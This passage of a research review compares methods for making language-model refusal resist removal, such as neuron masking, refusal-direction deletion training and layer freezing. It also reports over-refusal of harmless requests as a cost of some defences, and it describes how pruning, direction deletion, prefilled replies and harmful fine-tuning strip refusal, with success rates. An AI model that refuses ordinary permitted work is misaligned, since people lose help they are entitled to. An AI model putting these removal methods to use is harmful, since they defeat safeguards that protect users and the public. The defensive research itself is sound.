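| Addition by Subtraction | Up to about 5% in each layer, in stages | Once | Yes |

All three methods made pruning attacks much less effective. Across ten models, Mask2Shield cut attack successes from 80–279 out of 313 to 1–44. NeuronGuard cut the success rate of a pruning attack from 81–89% to 2–4% in three models. Addition by Subtraction cut the average harmfulness of replies in four models from 0.71–0.81 to 0.11–0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

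The effect on general ability varied. With Mask2Shield, Gemma-7B's maths score fell from 33.2% to 26.5%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose. Addition by Subtraction lowered one knowledge score by 3.2 points but changed most others by less, and over-refusal stayed at or below 4% in all four models. Gao and colleagues did not test NeuronGuard for over-refusal.

Mask2Shield led to over-refusal when used without its loss on harmless examples. Pruning attacks almost never succeeded, but between 27 and 73 out of 100 answers to ordinary maths problems contained refusal phrases, compared with none when the loss was included.

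### Random against targeted masking

Mask2Shield includes the most direct comparison. Ying and colleagues trained each of three models without a mask, with a random mask, and with a targeted mask of the same size. They then found and removed each trained model's refusal neurons.

| Successful attacks out of 313 | Original model | No mask | Random mask | Targeted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 253 | 220 | 209 | 2 |
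| Llama-3.2-3B | 236 | 120 | 103 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 260 | 225 | 217 | 4 |

The random mask was hardly better than no mask. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found the same in Gemma-2-2B and also tried several schedules for the targeted neurons.

| Training of Gemma-2-2B | Harmfulness after pruning |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.71 |
| No neurons masked | 0.52 |
| Random neurons, in stages | 0.50 |
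| All refusal neurons from the start | 0.38 |
| Random subsets of the refusal neurons | 0.31–0.41 |
| Refusal neurons, in stages | 0.23 |

Dropping random refusal neurons worked much better than dropping random neurons of any kind. Random dropout can therefore work if it often drops parts that refusal needs. The differences between schedules are less certain, because training longer with the best schedule raised the score from 0.23 to 0.32.

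These comparisons are weak evidence against layer dropout. The random masks covered only a small share of the neurons, while Attention Head-level Dropout removes half of all heads. Ying and colleagues also appear to have used the same random mask throughout training, in which case the model could learn to work without those neurons.

The other reason is that random dropout almost never removes all the important neurons at once. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, removing 183 well-chosen neurons was enough to weaken refusal in the original Qwen2.5-7B to a set threshold. Random dropout at a rate of 0.15 would switch off all 183 for a given token with a probability of about $10^{-151}$. If they contributed equally, dropout would typically change their total contribution by only about 3%, so training would put little pressure on the model to build a backup. Dropping layers at a rate of 0.2, however,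 removes any given set of three layers from one example in 125 on average.

Random dropping therefore trains backups much more effectively when the model is divided into a few large parts. But dropping a whole layer also removes thousands of neurons unrelated to refusal. A targeted mask can disable refusal while leaving nearly all of the model's other abilities intact, which may be why these methods need only short fine-tunes.

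Targeted masking, however, depends on correctly locating the components that matter for safety, and different methods give different results. Huang and colleagues found the most important heads in the middle and upper layers, but they report that earlier research using another method found them mainly in the early layers. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that their search can miss some refusal neurons and include others that do unrelated work. Random dropping doesn't require locating components first, so it can't miss one because of a faulty search.

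It is also unclear how much masking adds to thorough safety training. Plain fine-tuning left 220 successful attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B in the Mask2Shield experiment, but no more than 38 on Qwen2.5-7B in the Distributed Safety Alignment experiment. The attacks were similar and used the same 313 requests. Both the models and the training differed. Distributed Safety Alignment used 2,000 harmful requests instead of 600, and a learning rate 20 times as high. Masking may matter most when fine-tuning uses fewer harmful requests and a lower learning rate.

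Masking by itself was not enough in NeuronGuard either. With refusal training alone, the pruning attack succeeded 71% of the time. Adding the mask without the loss that keeps masked and unmasked outputs similar raised this to 78%, while the complete method reduced it to 4%.

### Whether the weak point moves

A model trained with its refusal neurons masked could come to depend on a different small group of neurons. All four targeted methods address this by searching the trained model for refusal neurons again before attacking it, instead of removing the ones they masked in training.

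Repeated attacks are a harder test because each round removes the neurons that took over refusal after the previous one. Distributed Safety Alignment held up fairly well, with successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B rising from 9 to 39 out of 313 after three rounds had removed 10,191 neurons. In a separate test, the original model's refusal weakened to a set threshold after 183 neurons were removed, while the trained model's took 8,004. That is close to the 8,000 neurons masked in training, which may be a coincidence, but it could also mean that the model tolerates losing about as many neurons as were masked. Repeating the test on models trained with smaller and larger masks would show which.

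With NeuronGuard, an attack with five rounds of pruning succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 83% without a defence. For Addition by Subtraction, increasing the number of rounds from 5 to 15 raised harmfulness only slightly in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.23 to 0.27, but more than doubled it in Llama-3-8B, from 0.11 to 0.25.

Pruning too many neurons leaves the model unable to produce valid text instead of just removing its refusals. Ying and colleagues removed increasing shares of the highest-scoring neurons from a Mask2Shield version of Llama-3.2-1B. With 5% removed, 18 attacks succeeded and 68% of replies were still valid text. With 10% removed, no reply was valid.

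Updating the mask during training may prevent refusal from becoming concentrated in another small group of neurons. In NeuronGuard, the pruning attack succeeded 1% of the time when the mask was updated every 50 or 100 steps, 4% at 200 steps, 10% at 400 and 26% at 800. Gao and colleagues also tried a mask that never changed, and the attack succeeded 29% of the time, but that version also used a different method to find the neurons.

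Updating the list of identified neurons is not always necessary, since Mask2Shield and Addition by Subtraction did well after identifying them only once. NeuronGuard trains on another task at the same time, which may shift refusal to new neurons faster. In Distributed Safety Alignment, random dropout could partly serve the same purpose as updating by discouraging the model from relying on any new small group of neurons.

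Protection often extended to kinds of damage that training had not included. After five rounds, a second pruning method succeeded on 0–6% of AdvBench requests against Mask2Shield models, compared with an average of 96% against undefended models. Distributed Safety Alignment cut successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 238 to 9 when the attacker chose neurons by their gradients, and from 87 to 4 when the attacker used another standard pruning rule.

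Distributed Safety Alignment gave mixed protection against deletion of the refusal direction. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack succeeded 289 times out of 313 after the training, compared with 299 before, as we would expect if many neurons had learned to write along the same direction. On Llama-3.2-3B, the same training reduced successes from 133 to 17. Addition by Subtraction reduced harmfulness after direction deletion in all four of its models, from 0.57–0.80 to 0.05–0.30.

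The two methods differ in several ways that could explain this. Distributed Safety Alignment changes only feed-forward weights, while Addition by Subtraction trains nearly the whole model and uses DPO to teach it to prefer safe answers over harmful ones. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test direction deletion on a version trained without masking, so the improvement may come from DPO rather than the mask. The same uncertainty applies to the drop in average attack success, from 42–69% to 13–33%, that they found on ten kinds of reworded harmful request.

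### Spread within layers and across layers

None of these five papers measures the spread of refusal across layers separately from its spread within them. *No Single Neuron of Failure* illustrates refusal moving to neurons in different layers after each round of pruning, but doesn't report how much each layer contributes. Huang and colleagues map the important heads by layer before training, but not afterwards.

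Neither training method requires refusal to spread across layers. With 32 heads in a layer and a drop rate of 0.5, all the heads drop out together about once in 4.3 billion draws, and the feed-forward part never drops out. NeuronGuard leaves 95% of the neurons in each layer running. A model could keep refusing under either method by copying the refusal mechanism to other heads or neurons in the same layer.

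A simple measure would separate the two kinds of spread. Let $s_\ell$ be the share of the total contribution to refusal that comes from layer $\ell$. The effective number of layers is then

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_\ell s_\ell^2}$$

which is 1 if a single layer contributes everything and 10 if ten layers contribute equally. The same formula applied to individual neurons gives the effective number of neurons. In the invented example below, 1,000 neurons contribute equally to refusal.

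| | All in layer 13 | 100 in each of ten layers, including layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of neurons | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Effective number of layers | 1 | 10 |
| Contribution left after removing 200 of the neurons | 80% | 80% |
| Contribution left after removing layer 13 | 0% | 90% |

A neuron-pruning test would give the same result for both models, even though one of them would lose all its refusals if layer 13 were removed. Distributed Safety Alignment already gives every neuron a score, so adding up the scores in each layer would give a first estimate of that layer's contribution with little extra computation. The estimate could be wrong, because neurons in ten layers might all depend on one detector in an earlier layer. Removing whole layers from the trained models would reveal such a dependence, and would also show whether masking neurons during training gives some protection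 against losing a layer.

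## Removing the refusal direction during training

If backups in different layers all write along the refusal direction, they don't protect a model when that direction is deleted. Two methods address this by deleting the direction during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it.

### One direction, erased at random

DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, is close to layer dropout applied to a single direction. Before training, the experimenters compute one refusal direction $\hat r$ from average activations and keep it fixed. During training, the stream $h$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ becomes

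$$h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} - Q_\ell\, M_{\ell,t}\,(\hat r \cdot h_{\ell,t})\,\hat r$$

$Q_\ell$ and $M_{\ell,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$. $Q_\ell$ selects layers, and $M_{\ell,t}$ selects tokens within those layers. The refusal direction is removed only where both are 1, so $p = 0.5$ removes it at a quarter of all layer-token positions on average.

The method draws at random whether to erase the refusal direction, separately for the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. Erasing the direction from a layer's own output is like skipping that layer, but keeps everything else the layer computes. Erasing it from the residual stream is a stronger intervention because it also removes what earlier layers wrote along that direction.

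The loss combines this damage with Qi and colleagues' idea of starting the reply with a harmful answer:

$$L = -0.2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y \mid x, z)\right] - 0.8\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

In the first term, $x$ is a harmful request, $z$ is the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and $y$ is the refusal that the model should switch to. The second term covers ordinary pairs of requests and answers, both harmful and harmless. The random erasure applies to both terms. Training takes one pass over 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 harmless requests of the kind that models often refuse.

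The method's two parts protect against different attacks. When Llama-3-8B was trained without the harmful openings, deleting its refusal direction still never worked as an attack, but attacks that wrote the start of the reply succeeded 83.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the full method.

### What the randomness contributes

The experimenters trained Llama-3-8B with several values of $p$ and then tried to delete the refusal direction in two ways. One attack used the direction from the original chat model, and the other used a new direction measured in the trained model. They also ran an automated search for strings of tokens that suppress refusal.

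| $p$ | Success with original direction | Success with new direction | Success of token search | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 50% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 34% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 22% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 2% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0% | 2% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 49.5% |

At $p = 0.3$, the model had learned to refuse without the original direction, but it now depended on a different direction that an attacker could find and delete almost as easily. This is the same problem as refusal moving to a new group of neurons. Testing only the original direction would have made the model look fairly safe.

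The sharp change between $p = 0.3$ and $p = 0.5$ is partly due to training erasing the signal more often. Suppose layer 12 writes a signal along the original refusal direction, layer 20 reads it, and training has eight chances to erase it from the stream in between. The signal survives with probability $(1-p^2)^8$, which is 92% at $p = 0.1$, 47% at 0.3 and 10% at 0.5. But this doesn't explain why the new direction also stops working as a target. Training erases only the original direction, so the loss doesn't prevent the model from depending on a single replacement.

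Erasing the refusal direction everywhere ($p = 1$) protected the model just as well as erasing it at random, so randomness doesn't seem to be what makes refusal survive. Randomness seems mainly to reduce over-refusal. A model trained at $p = 1$ never has the direction during training but has it in normal use, so it was never trained to distinguish harmful from harmless requests with the direction present. With $p = 0.5$, much of the direction remains during training.

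The sweep can't settle this, because raising $p$ changes both the amount of erasure and its randomness. A cleaner test would erase the same amount, but at a fixed set of layers. The over-refusal figures also depend on more than erasure, since refusal training with neither erasure nor harmful openings gave a rate of 39.5%.

Layer dropout has to keep some layers active, because a model with every layer skipped computes nothing useful, whereas a model can still work with one direction erased everywhere. The result for $p = 1$ therefore doesn't imply that layer dropout could work without randomness.

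### Costs and conflicting figures

Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 75.4% to 72.4%. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, fell from 6.89 to 5.94. Plain refusal training on the same data lowered the two scores to 70.5% and 6.27. The maths loss therefore probably comes from the fine-tuning in general, while erasing the direction may account for about a third of a point of the MT-Bench drop.

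The protection was weaker in Llama-2-7B. Deleting the original direction never worked after training, but deleting a newly measured one succeeded 36.9% of the time, compared with 90.4% before training. Refusal seems to have partly moved to a new direction, as it did in Llama-3-8B at $p = 0.3$.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* gives slightly different figures for the same setting, $p = 0.5$ on Llama-3-8B. Deleting a new direction succeeds 3.3% of the time in the sweep but 0.2% in the main results, and over-refusal is 28.5% in one place and 29.0% in another. These differences are small compared with the fall from 77.7%. Coalson and Hong's results are a bigger concern. They tested DeepRefusal on the same model and found success rates of 16.0% and 37.5% for two newly found directions.

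### Related methods and a harder test

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that DeepRefusal builds on. On harmful requests only, the method makes one random choice to delete the refusal direction at every layer or at none. It recomputes each layer's direction every four training steps. As an attack on Llama-3-8B, deleting the direction succeeded 53.3% of the time before this training, 10.4% after it, and 50.8% after plain refusal training.

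Others have had trouble getting similar results. When DeepRefusal recomputed the direction during training, an attack that deleted a new direction afterwards succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% when it used a separate direction for each layer. It found recomputed directions unstable. Separate directions may fail for another reason. If layer 5 loses only its own direction, a signal along layer 15's direction can pass through layer 5 unchanged. The attack deletes one direction at every layer, so the model would not have trained under the conditions the attack creates.

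Latent adversarial training damages the model in a more general way. An optimiser searches for the small change to the residual stream that most encourages a harmful answer, and the model learns to refuse despite it. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that this concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama-2-7B, although they had expected it to spread refusal over more. The two main directions of difference between harmful and harmless requests accounted for about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the ordinary chat model.

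After each model's own refusal direction was deleted, the adversarially trained model refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the ordinary model refused 20.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Layer 14 remained the most effective place to attack both models, so the training didn't move refusal to other layers. Layer dropout might behave differently, because the experiment disturbed only layer 4 and used optimised changes rather than random omissions. But the experiment shows that training a model under internal damage doesn't necessarily spread refusal across its layers.

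Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained several defences and attacked them with refusal directions measured in the defended models. One of these defences, ART, trains the model against deletion of the refusal direction at whichever layer does the most damage. Their own method, INSEP, makes harmful and harmless requests look more alike along the refusal direction, so attackers estimate it poorly. The table gives the average harm score, from 0 to 1, for Qwen2.5-7B. Heretic is a tool that automatically searches for an effective way to delete refusal directions.

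| Training | Standard deletion | Heretic |
|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Refusal feature adversarial training | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Refusal feature adversarial training hardly helped here. Brugere and colleagues used the published default settings for every model, which may not have suited this one. They did not test DeepRefusal. ART's result somewhat supports choosing damaging omissions over purely random ones, though *Fool's Gold* (2026) notes that attacks still succeeded 49–68% of the time in ART's own evaluation.

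### Ten directions, removed together

Coalson and Hong designed fail-closed alignment to prevent refusal from simply moving from one direction to the next. Their method works in rounds:

1. Find a direction that triggers refusal when added to the stream and prevents refusal when deleted. An optimiser starts from the difference between average activations and improves on it.
2. Add this direction to the list from earlier rounds.
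3. Delete every direction on the list, at all layers and tokens, whenever the model processes a harmful request.
4. Train the model to refuse under this damage. On harmless requests, delete nothing and train the model to match the original's word probabilities.
5. Repeat for ten rounds, then keep the version that best resists jailbreaks on a separate set of requests.

If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the first $k$ directions, step 3 replaces each stream vector $h$ with

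$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h$$

Suppose the first two directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the stream is (5, 5, 2). Deleting only the newer direction leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2), which still has a component of 0.8 along the older one. Deleting both leaves (0, 0, 2), so the model has to use the third dimension to refuse.

To test whether this matters, Coalson and Hong also trained a version of Llama-3-8B with only the newest direction deleted in each round. In both versions, five of the ten directions each made the model refuse more than 20% of harmless requests when added alone. But when the researchers cumulatively deleted all ten directions, attack success was 1% for the full method and 97% for the variant.

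In the variant, attack success rose steadily as more directions were removed. This suggests that each direction contributed only part of the refusal. If each had been a full backup for the others, attack success would have stayed near zero until the last one was removed. The variant's refusal was therefore distributed but not redundant, like the four layers in the opening example that each contribute 0.3 to a threshold of 1.0. Counting the directions that can trigger refusal would not have revealed this lack of redundancy.

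The 1% figure also has a limited meaning. The last round trained the model to refuse with exactly these ten directions removed, so the test shows only that training achieved its aim. An attacker would look for new directions, so Coalson and Hong found two in each trained model, one from average activations and one by optimisation, and deleted each separately. The last column gives the share of 50 harmless but dangerous-looking XSTest requests that each model answered.

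| Llama-3-8B | Success, averaged direction | Success, optimised direction | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 92.0% | 93.0% | 98% |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 2.0% | 16.0% | 26% |
| Latent adversarial training | 51.5% | 23.5% | 60% |
| DeepRefusal | 16.0% | 37.5% | 70% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 0% | 17.0% | 92% |

Refusal training with harmful openings resisted deletion about as well as fail-closed alignment, but the resulting model refused most of the harmless requests. The fail-closed model's 17.0% attack success rate was the highest among the four models trained with fail-closed alignment. In the other three, deleting either direction worked at most 1.5% of the time. The experimenters deleted only one new direction at a time, but an attacker could delete several.

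The fail-closed model also shows that over-refusal can be kept low without random erasure. Its training method deletes refusal directions everywhere on harmful requests but matches the original model's behaviour on harmless ones. This seems to conflict with the earlier advice to drop layers on both kinds of request, because the model could in principle learn to refuse whenever directions are missing. It apparently learned more than that shortcut, since it also resisted jailbreaks with every direction in place.

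### Resistance to jailbreaks

Across five models and six jailbreaks, the average attack success rate was 1.6% with fail-closed alignment, compared with 2.1–11.1% with the other defences. Latent adversarial training came closest, at 2.1%, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (adjusted $p$-value 0.051). Fail-closed alignment had a clearer advantage in usefulness, with its models answering an average of 88.5% of harmless requests, compared with 77.6% for the latent adversarially trained models.

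On Gemma-2-9B, the method did poorly against FlipAttack, a jailbreak that reverses the order of the words in a request and asks the model to restore and carry out the task. Fail-closed alignment reduced the attack's success rate from 82.0% to 21.5%, but DeepRefusal and latent adversarial training both reduced it to zero. Coalson and Hong suggest that Gemma-2-9B may be unusually good at decoding the reversed text, though the larger Qwen2.5-14B they tested was much less vulnerable.

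Fail-closed alignment has a more serious weakness. Llama-3-8B trained this way resisted deletion of ten directions, but it gave harmful answers 83.5–87.5% of the time when the reply was started for it with 5 to 25 tokens of compliance. A developer who wants protection against both attacks probably needs to train for both, as DeepRefusal does.

Deletion training should help with ordinary jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues took successful jailbreak prompts and reset the stream's component along the refusal direction to its usual level for harmful requests. Most of the attacks then failed. The prompts therefore worked partly by reducing activity along this direction, which should matter less in a model that can refuse without it.

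Some jailbreaks still got past the model that Yu and colleagues trained, including ones that made it answer in Italian. The team had measured the refusal direction with English instructions and suggests using more varied ones. Any method that removes directions chosen in advance has this limitation, because the training covers only the directions that the developer finds.

### Redundancy across layers and across directions

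Let $c_{\ell d}$ be the amount that layer $\ell$ contributes to refusal along direction $d$. In a simplified model where contributions add up, the total is

$$M = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{d} c_{\ell d}$$

If the contributions to refusal are arranged in a grid with one row per layer and one column per direction, layer dropout removes rows and direction removal removes columns. Consider three hypothetical models, each with contributions totalling 2.0, that refuse when at least 1.0 remains.

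| Arrangement | Left after losing one contributing layer | Left after losing one contributing direction |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers, all using one direction | 1.5 | 0 |
| One layer, using four directions | 0 | 1.5 |
| Four layers, each using its own direction | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Layer dropout favours the first and third arrangements equally, since they lose the same amount when a layer drops out, while fail-closed training favours the second and third equally. A developer who tests a model against only one kind of damage can't tell whether it has the third arrangement, which survives both kinds.

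Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, gives a reason to expect that ordinary training data will push layers towards a shared direction. Most refusals start in much the same way, often with the word "I". For an example whose refusal starts with token $r$, the gradient of the loss on that token with respect to the final stream is

$$g = -w_r + Wp$$

Here $w_r$ is the vector that the output step uses to score token $r$, and $Wp$ is the average of these vectors over all tokens, weighted by the model's current predictions. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the stream towards $w_r$. If every refusal starts with the same token, every example pushes the stream towards the same vector. Skipping layers changes which layers can supply the push but doesn't change the target.

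To measure how concentrated such changes are, Labunets uses stable rank, which is close to 1 when nearly everything lies along one direction and higher when several directions matter. For the table of first tokens in a dataset, it has a simple formula:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{\text{share of refusals with the most common first token}}$$

The stable rank of the training targets is 1 if all refusals start with "I". It is 2 if half do, however varied the other first tokens are, and 16 if 16 first tokens are equally common. The model's internal activity can be much more concentrated than the training targets. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the stable rank of this activity is about 1 to 3.

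Labunets then fine-tuned versions of this model to refuse 40 chemistry questions that it would normally answer, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Training continued until each version refused about 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, refusal-related activity was less concentrated in the middle and late layers, and deleting one direction removed fewer refusals.

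The evidence comes from one small model and harmless questions, and the experiment did not include attacks that delete several directions. Labunets doubts that varied openings would be a complete defence, but varying them takes almost no extra effort, so it would be a sensible addition to layer dropout.

Training with the refusal direction removed may also protect the model somewhat against other kinds of damage. Coalson and Hong removed neurons that were important for harmful requests but not for harmless ones. Attack success reached 88% in the original Llama-3-8B, with a 13% fall in accuracy on general tests, and 78% in the fail-closed version, with a fall of nearly 25%. They did not remove whole layers, so nobody knows whether the fail-closed model could also refuse without layer 13.

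### How close this comes to degeneracy

Of these methods, fail-closed alignment comes closest to what biologists call degeneracy, in which different structures can do the same job. There is some evidence that its refusal directions are not just copies of one another. On Llama-3-8B, two automated jailbreaks reduced activity along the first two directions by 53–58%, but along the next three by only 25–45%. If the directions were exact copies, activity along each would have fallen by the same proportion.

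The jailbreaks still reduced activity along all five directions, so the directions share some weaknesses. The model learned all five from the same 5,000 requests, so they may fail for the same reasons, which would limit how much safety ten directions add.

The method's rule for accepting a new direction also permits near-copies. A candidate of length 1 counts as new if the part of it outside the earlier directions is longer than 0.00001. With one earlier direction, a candidate only a thousandth of a degree away from it would pass. Training without the earlier directions encourages the model to develop a more different one, but the rule doesn't require it.

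Even directions separated by a wide angle can have much the same effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) measured separate directions for different categories of request that a model should decline. The directions were geometrically distinct, but according to Brugere and colleagues' summary of the results, strengthening any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Finding distinct directions is therefore not enough to show that a model has several different refusal mechanisms.

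The last five directions in Llama-3-8B are harder to interpret, because their average activity was close to zero on every kind of request. Coalson and Hong suspect that in later rounds the model learned to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms that a search for single directions can't capture. Such mechanisms would be the best candidates for degeneracy, since they would be of a different kind from the earlier ones, but nobody has identified them.

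All ten directions could also depend on a shared detector in one layer. Unlike direction removal, layer dropout penalises that dependence. Training with both methods would therefore penalise weaknesses that either would miss alone, provided that a short fine-tune leaves the model enough capacity to cope with the combination.

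## Whether added redundancy survives further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmful examples can change every layer at once, with each change making the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, whereas removing a layer, a neuron or a direction leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Redundant safety mechanisms that still work after parts of the model are removed may therefore all weaken together during fine-tuning.

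### Why the number of backups may not matter

In the toy model of layer dropout, the refusal margin $M$ is the sum of the layers' contributions $c_\ell$. An attacker who trains the model to answer a harmful request minimises the loss $\log(1 + e^M)$, whose slope with respect to any one contribution is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_\ell} = \frac{e^M}{1 + e^M}$$

This is the model's probability of refusing, and it is the same for every layer, so each update lowers every layer's contribution by the same amount. Layers that contributed nothing to refusal start to oppose it.

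Suppose that each update lowers each of 32 layers' contributions to refusal by at most 0.05. A margin of 8 can then fall below zero in six updates, whether one layer supplied all of it or four layers supplied 2 each. A margin of 16 takes at least eleven. Under these assumptions, backups slow the attack only if they raise the total margin. They may well do so, since a redundant model has a larger margin than it needs to refuse. But even doubling the number of updates would give little protection, because Qi and colleagues needed only six to make Llama-2-7B-Chat answer most harmful requests.

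The attacker also has no reason to use layer dropout, so once the attack begins, training no longer encourages the model to maintain backups. In a real model, however, training can't adjust each contribution to refusal independently, and some of the components that produce refusal may weaken much faster than others.

### What harmful fine-tuning leaves in place

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* examined what happens inside a model during such an attack. The experimenters fine-tuned six safety-trained models from four families on 5 to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training on 100 examples, which took 75 updates, cut the refusal rate from at least 91% to at most 6% in every model.

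After fine-tuning, the models could still recognise harmful requests. A simple classifier trained on the intact models' residual streams scored between 0.750 and 0.995 when applied to the fine-tuned ones. Much of this ability comes from pretraining, since three models without safety training scored 0.907 to 0.944 in a similar test, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for their safety-trained versions.

But fine-tuning had shifted the classifier's scores. With the cutoff set on the intact model, its accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 tests. A later layer that responds when the same signal reaches a fixed level could fail in the same way. Layer dropout might therefore add spare detectors for information that survives the attack, while the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it still fails.

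To find where refusal breaks down, the experimenters ran the intact and fine-tuned models on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's stream with the intact model's, then let the remaining fine-tuned layers finish the computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the stream at layer 12 (counting from 0) restored refusal to at most 5%, while replacing it at layer 15 restored refusal to 77–91%. A stream taken from a harmless request never raised refusal above 10%, so the content of the replacement mattered.

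In the paper, the transition depth is the shallowest layer that restores at least half of the achievable refusals. In all six models, it was deeper with 100 examples than with the smallest number that removed refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average moved from layer 12 with 5 examples to layer 17 with 50, and stayed there with 100.

As training increased from 50 to 100 examples, the average transition depth stayed the same in all six models, while the weight changes moved deeper in the four models where the experimenters tracked them, as measured by the depth that contained three quarters of the total squared change. They tested only eight layers per model, three to five layers apart, so they could have missed a small shift. Still, where a repair works is evidently a poor guide to where further training will change the weights.

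### Freezing the layers that seem to matter

A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers could freeze all the layers up to the transition depth. But even with these layers frozen, refusal was still 3% or less in all six models after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing layers 0 to 17 moved the transition from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28.

Freezing did make the answers less harmful. In OLMo-2-13B, the share of unsafe answers fell from 89–95% to 23–63%. Many replies contained neither a recognisable refusal nor any help. For example, the model might restate the request and comment that it was illegal.

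In 2025, Shen Li and colleagues proposed freezing only a band of middle layers. In four other models, this left refusal rates at 19% or less and worked no better overall than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. Freezing layers 8 to 11, which *Localizing Safety Alignment* singled out, would probably fail too, because the layers at both ends of the model could still change.

The most telling test for backups allowed only the last layer to change. The ranges below cover three training runs with 100 harmful examples.

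| Model | Refusal, all layers trainable | Refusal, only the last layer trainable | Unsafe answers, only the last layer trainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0–3% | 45–62% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–5% | 0–4% | 51–61% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–1% | 6–11% | 29–59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 7–10% | 0–3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–2% | 66–73% | 3–5% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–2% | 90–96% | 0% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, only the last of the 32 layers changed. Any backup refusal mechanisms in the other 31 were intact, but the last layer could override them. Layer dropout trains a model to cope with a missing layer, which is easier than coping with a layer that works against refusal.

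Changing only the first four layers was even more effective at weakening refusal, which fell to 32% or less in all six models. Between 50% and 95% of answers were unsafe. Every later layer received a distorted residual stream, so intact backups again did not help. Fine-tuning can change every layer that carries refusal, but it can evidently weaken refusal without doing so.

Some networks, such as the two OLMo models, are much harder to override from the last layer. None of the six models had safety training designed to build backups, so layer dropout might produce more networks like these.

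The experimenters also tried to repair models after the attack. They split the change to each trained weight matrix into simple patterns ranked by size, then removed the two largest. After short fine-tunes, this raised refusal to between 76% and 100% in four models, so a few large patterns had caused most of the loss of refusal. The repair worked less well after longer fine-tunes. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised refusal to 85% after one pass over the harmful data but only 34% after eight. An attacker who deliberately spread the change over more patterns defeated the repair completely.

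### Accidental damage and harmless fine-tuning

Freezing layers during fine-tuning can protect against a few harmful examples included by accident, even though it fails against a determined attacker. With 5 harmful examples, freezing layers 0 to 17 kept refusal in Llama-3.1-8B at 91–96%, compared with 0–5% without freezing. It still worked with 10 examples but had failed by 25.

The experimenters also mixed harmful examples into a harmless set of 100. With freezing, the refusal rate stayed at 74–92% when 5% of the examples were harmful, but fell to 8–14% when 15% were. Freezing would therefore help a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples by mistake, but an attacker could overcome it by adding more. Extra refusal margin from layer dropout might help in the same limited way.

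Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that other developers had fine-tuned on medical data. The model still refused plain harmful requests, but an automated search for jailbreak strings succeeded 31% of the time. They found that such fine-tuning can change which layer is the easiest place to find the refusal direction.

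They strengthened refusal without further training by changing the weights $W$ that write to the stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} W$$

Here $r$ is a refusal direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ is a small positive number. The change amplifies what the layer already writes along $r$. Using the original model's direction at the new layer cut the jailbreak's success rate to 4%, compared with 20% at the old layer and 25% for the medical model's own direction at the new layer. The layers above evidently still responded to the original direction. In this milder case, fine-tuning seems to have weakened refusal without destroying the parts that carry it out, and spare layers that write the same signal might help. However, the comparison covers only one model.

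### Spreading safety through the training data

Developers can also try to spread safety by varying the data instead of dropping parts of the network. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* compared versions of SmolLM2-1.7B whose pretraining had used different combinations of four ingredients:

- filtering, which kept only text that a classifier had rated safe
- rephrasing, which turned unsafe passages into educational or cautionary ones
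- tags that marked harmful content
- conversations in which the model refuses.

The experimenters gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after abliteration. The version with filtering and rephrasing refused more harmful requests than any other before abliteration but answered many of them afterwards. Adding either tags or refusals made refusal more durable, and refusal declined least in the version with all four ingredients.

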